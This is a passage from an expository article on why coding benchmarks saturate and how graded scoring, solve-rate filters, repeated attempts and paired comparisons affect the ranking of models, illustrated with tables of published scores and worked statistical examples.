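The medium problems separated the leading models very well. All the easy and medium percentages are multiples of 1/71, which suggests that each of those tiers had 71 problems in this test. On that assumption, the medium tier's saturation index was about 0.009, despite the small number of problems. The hard tier did not separate the models at all, because every score was zero. Its index was therefore 1, but the tier was stagnant rather than saturated. Jain and colleagues had set their limits to avoid this outcome.

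Models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported these LiveCodeBench Pro scores, all from their own test set-up:

| Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 74.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4% |

The comparison leaves out the strongest commercial models, so the best current score is probably higher. The top five scores here span 12.2 points, compared with 1.9 on LiveCodeBench. GLM 5.2 leads this table but ranks 93rd on the Vals AI leaderboard for LiveCodeBench, with 69.50%. A model should not do worse on the easier benchmark, so the low score is probably due to how Vals AI ran the test, not the model's ability.

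These figures cannot be compared with the 2025 ones because each is a single total with no breakdown by difficulty. Other evaluators use different parts of the benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports results only for the easy and medium problems from two sets of 166 and 167, covering roughly the first and second quarters of 2025. Meta's *muse spark eval methodology* uses Codeforces problems from April to June 2025, with solutions in C++. The information available to the models can also vary. Some problems have links to images in their footnotes, and *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the models had no tools to open them.

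Ratings are easier to compare over time. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which collects published results, lists 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026. The Elo formula then gives a rough idea of what each model can do at the upper edge of LiveCodeBench's Codeforces problems and at the two boundaries between tiers in LiveCodeBench Pro:

| Model and rating | Problem rated 1300 | Problem rated 2000 | Problem rated 3000 |
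|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 392 | 0.5% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| o4-mini-high, 2116 | 99% | 66% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2887 | almost 100% | 99% | 34% |

If these estimates are about right, the easy tier is now close to saturation and the hard tier has started to separate models. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty can therefore stay useful longer than one with a narrow range, because the problems that separate the best models change as the models improve. However, at any given time, many of its problems are too easy or too hard to separate those models.

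Benchmark builders can also run out of harder contests, because contests are written for people to solve and few are harder than the IOI and the top Codeforces rounds. During IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a specialised version of Nemotron under the contestants' time and submission limits, using up to 760 GPUs. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. That run used far more computing power and many more attempts than a normal benchmark test, so single-attempt scores on these problems still have room to rise.

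### The argument that pass/fail grading causes saturation

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much of saturation comes from the grading, though the usual explanation is that the problems have become too easy. A pass/fail test discards most of what an evaluator could learn from each attempt. They re-analysed published results from eight benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

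One analysis tested whether the top ten agents on three of its benchmarks could be told apart. It went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's top agent. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and three tiers in September 2024, but 3.6 points and one tier in September 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, also had one tier, and OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a desktop computer, had two.

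The ten SWE-bench agents each solved 76–80% of the problems and together solved 91%, so unsolved problems remained. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark looks closer to stagnant than saturated. Faulty grading partly explains why the scores did not separate the agents well. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while agents next to each other in the ranking were at most 1.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but so did removing the same share of passes at random. The order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise, and better tests alone did not make it reliable.

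The other five benchmarks measure a quantity, such as a program's speed or a contest score, so Dong and colleagues could grade the same attempts in several ways. They set a reference for each task, for example the score of the median human contestant, and compared three grading methods. One passed or failed each attempt against the reference. The other two gave partial credit, which either stopped rising at the reference (capped credit) or kept rising above it (graded credit).

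| Benchmark | What it measures | Attempts above the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Score in optimisation contests | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Speed of numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Speed of real software projects | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Results in machine-learning contests | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
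| METR | Performance against skilled humans | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

ALE-Bench strongly supports the argument. Optimisation contests usually have no known best answer, and contestants compete to get as close to it as they can. Five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, so pass/fail grading makes them look equal even though some win by far more than others. Graded scoring, which credits the margin above this human reference, separates the top ten again. On AlgoTune, it splits the models into one more tier. On SWE-fficiency and MLE-bench, pass/fail grading already separated the leaders, and graded scoring did no better or slightly worse. Graded scoring seems to help mainly when many attempts already beat the reference, as the authors also conclude.

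A small re-run of Terminal-Bench tasks illustrates how pass rates can miss differences between models. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, every attempt by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two.

### How the graded score works

Let *J* be the measured quantity, such as how many times faster a program has become. The benchmark builder fixes a baseline, *J*_base, which earns 0, and a reference, *J*_ref, which earns 1. An attempt that fails the correctness check gets 0. Any other attempt gets:

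score = log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3

Suppose the baseline is the original program, with a speedup of 1, and the expert's version is 4 times as fast. A model that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. Because the score is logarithmic, each doubling adds half a point, and the unit of time makes no difference. The maximum score of 3 keeps one very large speedup from dominating the average.

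Dong and colleagues also tested whether a higher pass mark would have the same effect. On ALE-Bench, they raised the mark from the median human's result to the contest winner's. This separated the top ten of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. The higher mark shifted the range of ability that the benchmark could measure but did not widen that range. The experiment kept the same 40 problems, so it did not test what happens when a builder adds new ones, as Zheng and colleagues did. LiveCodeBench Pro measures a wide range of ability with pass/fail grading because its problems vary so much in difficulty.

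### Graded scores for contest problems

Graded scoring suits optimisation contests and some programming games. In TIS-100, players program a tiny imaginary computer, and the game counts the steps a program takes, the processing units it occupies and the instructions it contains. Players have been improving their programs on a public leaderboard for a decade. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard. On 18 of the 55 puzzles, the models found new best trade-offs between the three counts, and they set three outright records for the fewest steps. Pass/fail grading would have scored those programs the same as any other working program. But a program can improve on one count and get worse on another, so the three counts do not yield a single ranking.

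LiveCodeBench problems, by contrast, have one correct result. If the correct output is 4, a program that prints 5 is wrong, and no program can be more correct than one that prints 4. Dong and colleagues accept this limit. For such tasks, they can offer stricter tests and a separate record of cost, but they cannot grade quality unless someone rewrites the task around a quantity. They found a suitable quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified problems they sampled.

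One option is to grade running time, which the judge already measures but uses only to check that a program finishes within the limit. This would spread the models out. However, contest organisers usually set the limit so that only an efficient algorithm can pass. Much of the difference in speed among passing programs would therefore come from low-level tuning and the choice of programming language. That is a real skill, but not the one most people want a LiveCodeBench score to measure.

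Some contests award partial credit. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks with smaller or simpler inputs, so a slow but correct program can earn points on some of them. *LiveOIBench* uses the official partial scores from informatics olympiads. These scores give more information about models that cannot yet solve a whole problem, but they do not help once models can, because full marks are still the maximum. Capped credit similarly left the top ten on ALE-Bench in one tier.

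Another approach compares correct answers with each other. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a judge to compare pairs of answers to questions that the three strongest reference models all get right. These comparisons provide information about the models, but less when a question must be solved by more models, up to eight, to be included. One reason is that the stricter requirement removes questions that weaker models fail, and those are the questions where a strong correct answer is easiest to tell from a weak one. A judge could compare programs on clarity or style, but that would give up the automatic grading that makes contest problems convenient.

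Speed can also separate models with similar scores. Among the top ten on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard, the average time per problem ranges from 14.5 seconds for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 5 minutes 38 seconds for Qwen 3.8 Max. Speed matters to buyers, but it depends on the provider's hardware as well as the model, and a faster model can't necessarily solve harder problems.

Builders who want to keep ordinary contest problems and pass/fail grading therefore have to make the problems harder. They can wait for new contests, rewrite old problems or drop the ones that current models solve. But using models' own results to set the difficulty does not always separate the best models. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues set the pass mark for each ALE-Bench problem at the level that half of the older models reached. The top ten newer models still ended up in one tier, and so did the top ten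 older models. A mark that half of all models can reach is probably too low to separate the best of them.

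## Rules for removing problems that models solve

A *solve-rate filter* removes candidate problems that current models solve too often. The *panel* is the set of models whose results decide which problems stay, and the *kept set* is the set of problems that remain. Benchmark builders apply these filters in quite different ways, so the same candidates can yield very different benchmarks.

### The rule and its four choices

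Suppose a panel of *m* models makes *k* attempts each at every one of *N* candidate problems, and model *j* passes *c*ᵢⱼ of its attempts on problem *i*. The pooled solve rate of the problem is:

*r*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ₁ + *c*ᵢ₂ + … + *c*ᵢₘ) / (*m* × *k*)

The filter keeps problem *i* if *r*ᵢ < *t*, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. *Retention* is the number of problems kept divided by *N*. The builder has to choose the panel, the number of attempts, the threshold and how to treat ties (problems with *r*ᵢ = *t*).

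Extra attempts can remove more or fewer problems, depending on the threshold. Some filters drop a problem only if a single model passes every attempt. If the model has a 90% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, such a filter drops it 90% of the time with one attempt, 66% with four and 35% with ten. If the chance is 50%, these figures are 50%, 6% and 0.1%. More attempts therefore make this filter drop fewer problems, and the ones it drops are more reliably easy. A filter that drops a problem after a single pass removes more problems with more attempts, because each attempt gives the model another chance to solve it.

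Ties matter when the solve rate can take only a few values. With seven models and one attempt each, a problem has between zero and seven passes, so changing the rule from keeping problems with "at most three" passes to "fewer than three" would remove every problem that exactly three models solved. Ties also matter when a builder sorts problems by passes and keeps a fixed number, because many problems may share the pass count at the cutoff.

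Some benchmark builders count the models that solve a problem instead of pooling attempts. The two methods agree when each model has one attempt but can differ otherwise. If one model passes all four of its attempts and another fails all four, the pooled solve rate is 50%, the same as if each had passed two. But if a single pass counts as solving the problem, one model has solved it in the first case and both have in the second.

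### AutoCodeBench: one model, ten attempts

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of just one model to remove easy problems from a benchmark that language models had largely written. DeepSeek-V3 turned code from GitHub into self-contained programs and wrote inputs for them. Running the programs on those inputs gave the expected outputs, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the problem statements. Unlike contest problems, these had no record of how people had done on them, so the benchmark needed another measure of difficulty.

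The builders had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which they describe as moderately capable, attempt each problem ten times, and they discarded the problems it solved every time. In the notation above, *m* = 1, *k* = 10 and *t* = 1. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems. The filter is lenient, since a problem stays even if the model solves it nine times out of ten. Another model then checked the tests against the problem statements, and the builders sampled for variety, which left 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages.

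DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite never solved 2,428 of these problems (62%) in ten attempts. Its results cannot show how hard those problems are, because a problem slightly beyond the model and one that no model can solve both give zero passes. Tests with more than 30 models gave a better idea of difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had the highest score, 52.4%, and 74.8% of the problems were solved by at least one model.

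The filter also worked unevenly across languages. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in less common programming languages, so it fails some easy problems there and the filter keeps them. Chou and colleagues suggest that this is why the best models did better in those languages. Claude Opus 4 scored 40.3% in Python, 68.9% in Racket and 80.3% in Elixir. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Claude Opus 4 also scored 74.9% in C#, which the researchers count as a popular language.

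### Aider's polyglot set: at most three of seven models

Aider is a tool for writing code with a language model. Its polyglot benchmark, released in December 2024 (Aider, 2024), consists of exercises in six languages from Exercism, a website that teaches programming. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the benchmark contains the 225 exercises that three or fewer of seven top coding models solved, and the aim was for top models to score between 5% and 50%.

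The rule nearly guarantees that range for the panel. At most three of the seven models solved each exercise, so their average score on the results used for filtering cannot exceed 3/7, or 43%. An individual model could still score above 50%.

This limit does not apply to later models. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 72.0% for both OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which came out in the spring of 2025, so the scale needed recalibrating again within about half a year.

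The filter also depends on what counts as a solve. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the leaderboard gives a model two attempts at each exercise and shows it the test results if the first attempt fails. A filter that counts solves on either attempt removes more exercises than one that counts only first attempts, even with the same seven models and threshold.

### BigCodeBench-Hard: model failures plus other signs of difficulty

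BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that require a program to combine functions from existing software libraries. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) sets out how its builders reduced them to 148:

1. Keep tasks that closely resemble a question people asked on the programming forum Stack Overflow. An automatic comparison with an archive of 10.4 million questions and answers left 626 tasks.
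2. Keep tasks that need more than two libraries.
3. Keep tasks whose reference solution is longer than 426 tokens (words or word fragments), the average for the full benchmark.
4. Keep tasks that fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard solve.

The selected tasks make up 13% of the full benchmark and 24% of the tasks that resemble users' questions. The announcement does not give separate counts for the last three conditions, so it is unclear how many tasks the solve-rate filter removed. Later descriptions can leave out some of the selection conditions. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), for example, lists the three difficulty conditions but not the comparison with Stack Overflow.

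Requiring several signs of difficulty makes the set depend less on the panel of models. A short task that uses two libraries stays out even if a new batch of models fails it. But length and library count are only rough guides to difficulty, so the rule can exclude a short task that is hard because it needs an unusual idea.

The panel was the whole leaderboard, which had 96 models when the subset came out, from small open models to the best commercial ones. The builders didn't have to choose a panel, but which tasks counted as "hard" depended on which models people had submitted. Adding 30 weak models to the leaderboard would push some tasks below a 50% solve rate without any change to the tasks. The builders present this dependence on current models as an advantage, since they could update the subset periodically to keep it challenging.

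### ContextBench: tasks on which models differ

*ContextBench* (2026) measures whether coding agents find the parts of a software project they need to read before fixing a problem. It pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and removed duplicates, leaving 3,100. It then excluded tasks that most models solve, tasks on which models' results barely differ, and tasks that require little context, typically fewer than four separate pieces of code. This left about 1,500 tasks, or 48%. A manual review reduced the set to 1,136 by removing tasks such as large-scale renaming, which touch many files but require little thought.

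The exclusion of tasks on which models barely differ goes beyond an upper limit on the solve rate. If a share *q* of the panel solves a task, with one attempt per model, the variance of the results is:

variance = *q* × (1 − *q*)

The variance of a task's pass/fail results across models is 0.25 when half the models succeed, 0.09 when either 10% or 90% do, and zero when all succeed or all fail. A strict variance rule therefore removes unsolved tasks as well as easy ones. Yet the main text of *ContextBench* describes prioritizing tasks that few or no agents had solved. It gives no cut-off for either rule, so another builder could not reproduce the selection from the description.

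High variance does not guarantee that a task separates strong models from weak ones. Half of a panel might pass because of luck, or because the project happened to be in the weaker models' training data. The appendix refers to variance "across different capability levels", which suggests the builders wanted tasks on which stronger models do better. Test designers call this discrimination. Measuring it requires comparing each model's result on the task with its overall ability.

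The builders took the results from the public leaderboards of the four source benchmarks. This avoids running the agents again, but the panel of agents differs between benchmarks. A task may have few solves because it is hard or because its leaderboard lists only a few weak agents.

### Why builders filter

Cost is a strong reason to remove problems that models solve. Steel.dev puts one run of Aider's 225 exercises at about $20 for o4-mini and $66 for Claude Opus 4, and repeated attempts multiply that. Hugging Face recommends BigCodeBench-Hard for evaluators with a limited budget. Filtering can also save human work. For *ContextBench*, six authors and a group of developers spent four months marking the code needed for each task, and twice as many tasks would have taken much more work.

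Builders also want to leave room for models to improve. Chou and colleagues consider very simple problems meaningless for testing current models, and the target range for Aider's benchmark reflects the same concern.

A third aim of removing problems that models solve is to spread the scores out. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), which tests how different prompts affect models' behaviour, uses BigCodeBench-Hard because models do so well on the easier tasks that differences between prompts would be hard to see. Running only the harder tasks makes sense for that purpose.

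Removing problems that models solve can widen the gap between their scores without adding evidence that one model is better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repository benchmark of 642 tasks, includes a Hard split of 51 tasks that its builders selected using model failures and expert audits. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solves 30. Astra's lead is 16 tasks either way, which is 2.5 percentage points on the full benchmark and 31 on the Hard split. The split makes the difference easier to see and measurable with fewer tasks, but it does not add any tasks on which Astra did better.

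The smaller version of AutoCodeBench gives a mixed result. To build it, Chou and colleagues sorted the problems by how many of the tested models had solved them and removed those with fewer than two solves. From the rest they took roughly 1,500 with the lowest counts, ending with 1,586, or 40% of the full benchmark. This amplified some differences much more than others:

| Model | Full benchmark | Lite version |
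|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 50.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.2% | 10.8% |

All three scores are for the models' reasoning modes. Among these, Claude Opus 4 ranks first and DeepSeek-R1 fifth on both versions. The gap between Claude Opus 4 and the small Qwen model grew by 12.5 points, while its gap with DeepSeek-R1 grew by only 0.8 points, from 2.2 to 3.0. The standard error of that smaller gap also rises, from about 1.1 to 1.7 points, because the Lite version has fewer problems. The Lite version therefore widens the gap between strong and weak models but does not make the leading models easier to tell apart.

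The best models score higher on the Lite version because it excludes problems that almost nobody solved. LiveCodeBench's limits on problem ratings also removed the hardest problems. Requiring a minimum number of solves makes current scores more informative, but it also removes problems that future models might be the first to solve.

### Weak, strong and mixed panels

A hypothetical set of 100 problems illustrates the effect of the panel. A weak, a middling and a strong model all solve 30 of them. Only the middling and strong models solve another 30, only the strong model solves a further 25, and none solves the last 15. For simplicity, each model either always solves a given problem or never does.

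| Filter | Problems kept | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Drop what the weak model solves | 70 | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| Drop what the strong model solves | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drop what at least two of the three solve | 40 | 0% | 0% | 63% |

Filtering with a panel of weak models removes only the easiest problems. This avoids shrinking the benchmark too much but does little to stop the best models from reaching the maximum score. The strong model solves 55 of the 70 remaining problems every time.

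Removing every problem that a strong panel of models solves leaves almost nothing once the models are good enough. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, frontier models solve about 99% of the 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, fails only four, so dropping every task it solved would leave just those four. The benchmark's Hard split instead contains 51 selected tasks, on which systems score between 52.9% and 98.0%. Even this split does not separate the top four systems, and the paper concludes that ranking them would require harder tasks than its public set contains.

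When only a few failures remain, test conditions such as the time limit can also affect which problems are kept, because the filter counts running out of time the same as giving a wrong answer. In the same benchmark, 78 of Gemini's runs reached the 50-minute time limit, and 13 of those failed. Gemini might have solved some of these tasks with more time.

In the example, the mixed panel keeps exactly the problems that the middling model fails. Filtering by a panel is the same as filtering by one of its models whenever stronger models solve everything that weaker ones do. For example, a rule that keeps problems solved by at most three of seven models then keeps those that the fourth-strongest model fails. A 50% threshold on a large leaderboard likewise amounts to filtering by a model near the middle. Many of the kept problems may be easy for every leading model, particularly if the leaderboard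 includes many old or small models. The pass marks that Dong and colleagues based on older models' results had the same weakness.

A stronger model does not always solve every problem that a weaker one solves. On AutoCodeBench, the best model solved about half of the problems, while all the models together solved about three quarters, so weaker models must have solved many problems that the best one failed. Which problems a filter removes therefore depends on which abilities the panel's models share as well as on how strong they are. If several of them come from one developer and have the same strengths, the filter will keep fewer problems that suit those strengths, which can put the panel's models and related ones at a disadvantage.

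### Selecting problems without a solve-rate filter

Benchmark builders can use human judgements instead of model results to remove tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, professional developers rated how clearly each task's description and tests defined it and how long a developer would need to solve it. The builders then removed poorly defined tasks. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) reports that models scored significantly higher on the reduced set. Quality filtering can thus raise scores, whereas removing tasks because models solve them lowers the panel's scores. OpenAI later found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified that the review had missed.

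A builder could also use the time estimates to select harder tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that developers estimated 194 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 longer. Keeping only those estimated at more than an hour would leave 45. Contest ratings, which Zheng and colleagues used for the tiers of LiveCodeBench Pro, serve the same purpose and draw on far more people.

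These selections don't use model results, so a new model's score cannot drop because its own results helped decide which problems to remove. The ratings also stay the same when better models appear. However, difficulty differs between people and models. A developer may need an hour to rename a variable throughout a large project, which a model may do in seconds. A human-rated set can therefore still contain many problems that every leading model solves.

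Builders who only want to save money can choose a smaller set that resembles the full benchmark. *Pairing Matters* compares 18 combinations of models and coding tools on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The mix of difficulty is similar, with tasks of less than 15 minutes making up 35% of this subset and 39% of the full set. But the researchers deliberately gave smaller projects more weight, so Django accounts for 33% of the subset, compared with 46% of the full set. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* also uses 100 tasks, drawn from BigCodeBench. Of these, 14 come from the Hard subset, which is close to its share of the full benchmark.

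A builder can also use model results to find a subset that reproduces the full benchmark's ranking of models. The builder uses the full results of many models to calculate how each would score on candidate subsets, then chooses a subset that puts the models in nearly the same order. It will usually need some problems that leading models solve, because those problems separate the weaker models. The builder should then check the match on models that weren't used in the selection, since a subset can fit one group of models by chance.

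Such a subset is useful when the full benchmark still works but costs too much to run. It does not fix saturation, because if the best models are tied on the full benchmark, they will also be tied on a subset that reproduces its results.

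## How many problems remain and how much harder they are

The share of problems a filter removes depends on the spread of the solve rates as well as their average. Suppose a model scores 69% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it has a 69% chance of solving each problem. On the second, it always solves 69% of the problems and never solves the rest. A filter that drops problems the model solves in all four of its attempts would remove about 23% of the first benchmark and 69% of the second.

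### From solve rates to retention

Most benchmarks fall between those extremes. For example, a benchmark might have 500 problems, where a model solves each of 300 easy problems with probability 0.95, each of 100 medium ones with probability 0.5 and each of 100 hard ones with probability 0.1. Its expected score is (285 + 50 + 10) / 500, or 69%. The model attempts each problem four times, and the filter drops those it solves every time.

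If the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, it passes all *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ. Therefore:

expected retention = 1 − average of *p*ᵢᵏ

| Problems | Chance of solving | Chance of four passes | Expected number dropped | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy | 95% | 81.45% | 244.35 | 55.65 |
| 100 middling | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25 | 93.75 |
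| 100 hard | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 99.99 |
| **500 in all** | | | **250.61** | **249.39** |

About 249 problems remain, a number that typically varies by chance by about seven in either direction. Easy problems fall from 60% of the benchmark to 22%, while hard ones rise from 20% to 40%. The filter keeps nearly all the hard problems regardless of why they are hard, including any whose faulty tests reject correct programs.

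The new score follows from the old one. Each dropped problem had a solve rate of 100%, so removing it takes one full solve from the total. The model's attempts were worth 345 solved problems on average, and 250.6 of those leave. The remaining 94.4, divided by 249.4 problems, give a score of 38%. In general, if *S* is the score before filtering and *D* is the share of problems dropped:

score on the kept set = (*S* − *D*) / (1 − *D*)

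This formula needs no assumption about the spread of solve rates. But it applies only to the attempts that decided the selection.

### Why the score rises on fresh attempts

If the same model attempts the 249 problems again, it should solve 0.95 × 55.65 + 0.5 × 93.75 + 0.1 × 99.99 = 109.7 of them, or 44%. Its score would rise by six points although neither the model nor the problems have changed.

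Most of this rebound comes from the easy problems. An easy problem stays only if the model fails it at least once in four attempts, so the ones kept are those it failed by chance. The model passed 73% of its original attempts on them, but its chance of solving each one is still 95%. The middling problems add a little, as their pass rate rises from 46.7% to 50%, and the hard ones add almost nothing.

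Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Results selected for being unusually low tend to be closer to average the next time. For the same reason, the model's solve rate on the dropped problems would fall from 100% during selection to about 94% on fresh attempts.

The rebound depends strongly on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Problems kept | Score on the selecting attempts | Score on fresh attempts | Rebound |
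|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 0% | 31.1% | 31.1 points |
| 4 | 249 | 37.8% | 44.0% | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 320 | 51.6% | 54.4% | 2.8 points |

With a single attempt, the filter keeps exactly the problems the model failed, so the model's score on that attempt must be zero. With ten attempts, the number Chou and colleagues used for AutoCodeBench, the rebound on new attempts is small.

Adding problems does not reduce the rebound, which would still be six points with 50,000 problems in the same proportions and four attempts each. More tasks do reduce a related effect on leaderboards, which Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call the winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?*. The top-ranked model owes its place partly to luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. When they used half of each benchmark's tasks to rank models and the other half to score them, the first-placed model's score was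 off by 2.4 points on average. In their analysis, this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, because luck on individual tasks averages out. A solve-rate filter selects each problem separately, so only more attempts per problem reduce the luck.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a general knowledge test of 2,500 expert-written questions, shows a rebound in practice. The researchers rejected questions that leading models could answer. For multiple-choice questions, they required the models to do worse on average than random guessing. Yet on the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. The researchers attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and they chose not to filter again. Guessing alone could produce nearly 5 points, because 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. The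 rebound is much smaller than the 31 points in the one-attempt example, probably because there were few questions that the models could answer half the time.

Builders should therefore run the models again after filtering and report only the new results. Otherwise, in the example, a model that took part in the selection would score 38%, while an identical model tested later would score 44%. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, describes scoring models on problems chosen with their own outputs as a form of circular analysis. Running the models again removes the part of the disadvantage that comes from luck, but not any part that comes from lasting differences in which problems each model tends to fail.

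### What repeated runs on LeetCode show

The size of the rebound depends on how many problems a model solves only some of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks, the spread of solve rates across problems follows a curve that depends only on the model's average score. For a model that scores 69%, this curve puts many problems near 0% or 100% and fewer in between. Applying the four-out-of-four rule to this curve would leave about 259 of 500 problems, on which the model would score 40% in the attempts used for selection and 46% in fresh ones. These figures are close to those in the example, so the example's three groups are a reasonable approximation of a real benchmark.

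In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found even fewer problems that a model solves only some of the time. They took the 100 newest free LeetCode problems in March 2026 and later dropped one because of missing responses. They ran 16 models on the other 99, five times with each of two prompts, and submitted all the programs to LeetCode's own judge. With the more detailed prompt, models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems on average.

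Their totals make it possible to apply the filter to real results. The table shows what would happen if each model's own runs decided which problems to drop, using a rule of five passes out of five:

| Model | Score on all 99 | Solved five times out of five | Kept | Score on the kept set, same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 75 | 24 | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47 | 52 | 23.1% |
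| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 35 | 64 | 9.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 32 | 67 | 3.6% |

Filtering by the strongest model would leave only 24 problems. On fresh runs, Gemini would probably score about 49% rather than 45%, judging by the curve Zhou and colleagues fitted to its solve rates. Qwen-Turbo's score would barely rise, because its results varied little from run to run.

Even all 99 problems did not give a reliable ranking of the models. Of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate at the 95% level. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but its plausible ranks ran from first to third, and it led in only 57% of random resamples of the problems and runs. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 had a single plausible rank, fourteenth.

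Running each problem five times improved precision less than one might expect, because repeated runs on one problem give little information about how a model would do on a different one. GPT-4.1 had 495 graded runs, and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct interval for new problems of the same kind is 18.2 points wide. For these 99 problems alone, it is 4.1 points wide, because the choice of problems no longer adds uncertainty. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. These figures come from one benchmark and a fairly low randomness setting, and models vary more from run to run at higher settings.

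### What a smaller benchmark costs in precision

The same two sources of uncertainty determine how much precision a filter costs. Let *B* be the variance of the model's chances of success between problems, and let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much its results vary from run to run. With *N* problems and *k* attempts at each, the standard error is:

SE = √[(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *N*]

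In the worked example, filtering changes *B* from 0.117 to 0.106 and *W* from 0.097 to 0.141. Run-to-run variation increases because the model solves most of the problems the filter removes almost every time. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. Its last row is for a set of 91 problems with the same mix as the kept set. This is the size of LiveCodeBench-Plus, which *BenchEvolver* introduced as a harder successor to LiveCodeBench.

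| Problems | Score | One attempt each | Four attempts each | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 249 | 44% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 91 | 44% | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. With one attempt per problem, that is about ±4 points on the full set, ±6 on the kept set and ±10 on the set of 91. Extra attempts help more after filtering than before, but a score on 91 problems with unlimited attempts is still less certain than a score on 249 problems with one attempt each.

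A benchmark of harder problems still needs a large enough sample. Wang considers the argument that a few very hard problems could be enough, since nobody solves them by guessing. The argument holds for a famous open problem, where a single solution is remarkable. But once models solve some of the problems in a set and fail others, comparing the models requires the usual statistics.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

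The standard errors above describe one model's score. For comparing two models, an evaluator can do better by looking at both results on each problem, known as a paired comparison. If both models solve the easy problems and fail the hard ones, a set with more easy problems raises both scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. The variance of the difference takes this into account:

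Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term is the covariance, which is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

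Paired comparison also shows why filtering can widen a gap without adding evidence, as it did on the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Suppose each model makes one attempt per problem, *b* is the number of problems that only the first model solves, and *c* is the number that only the second solves. The difference is significant, roughly, if:

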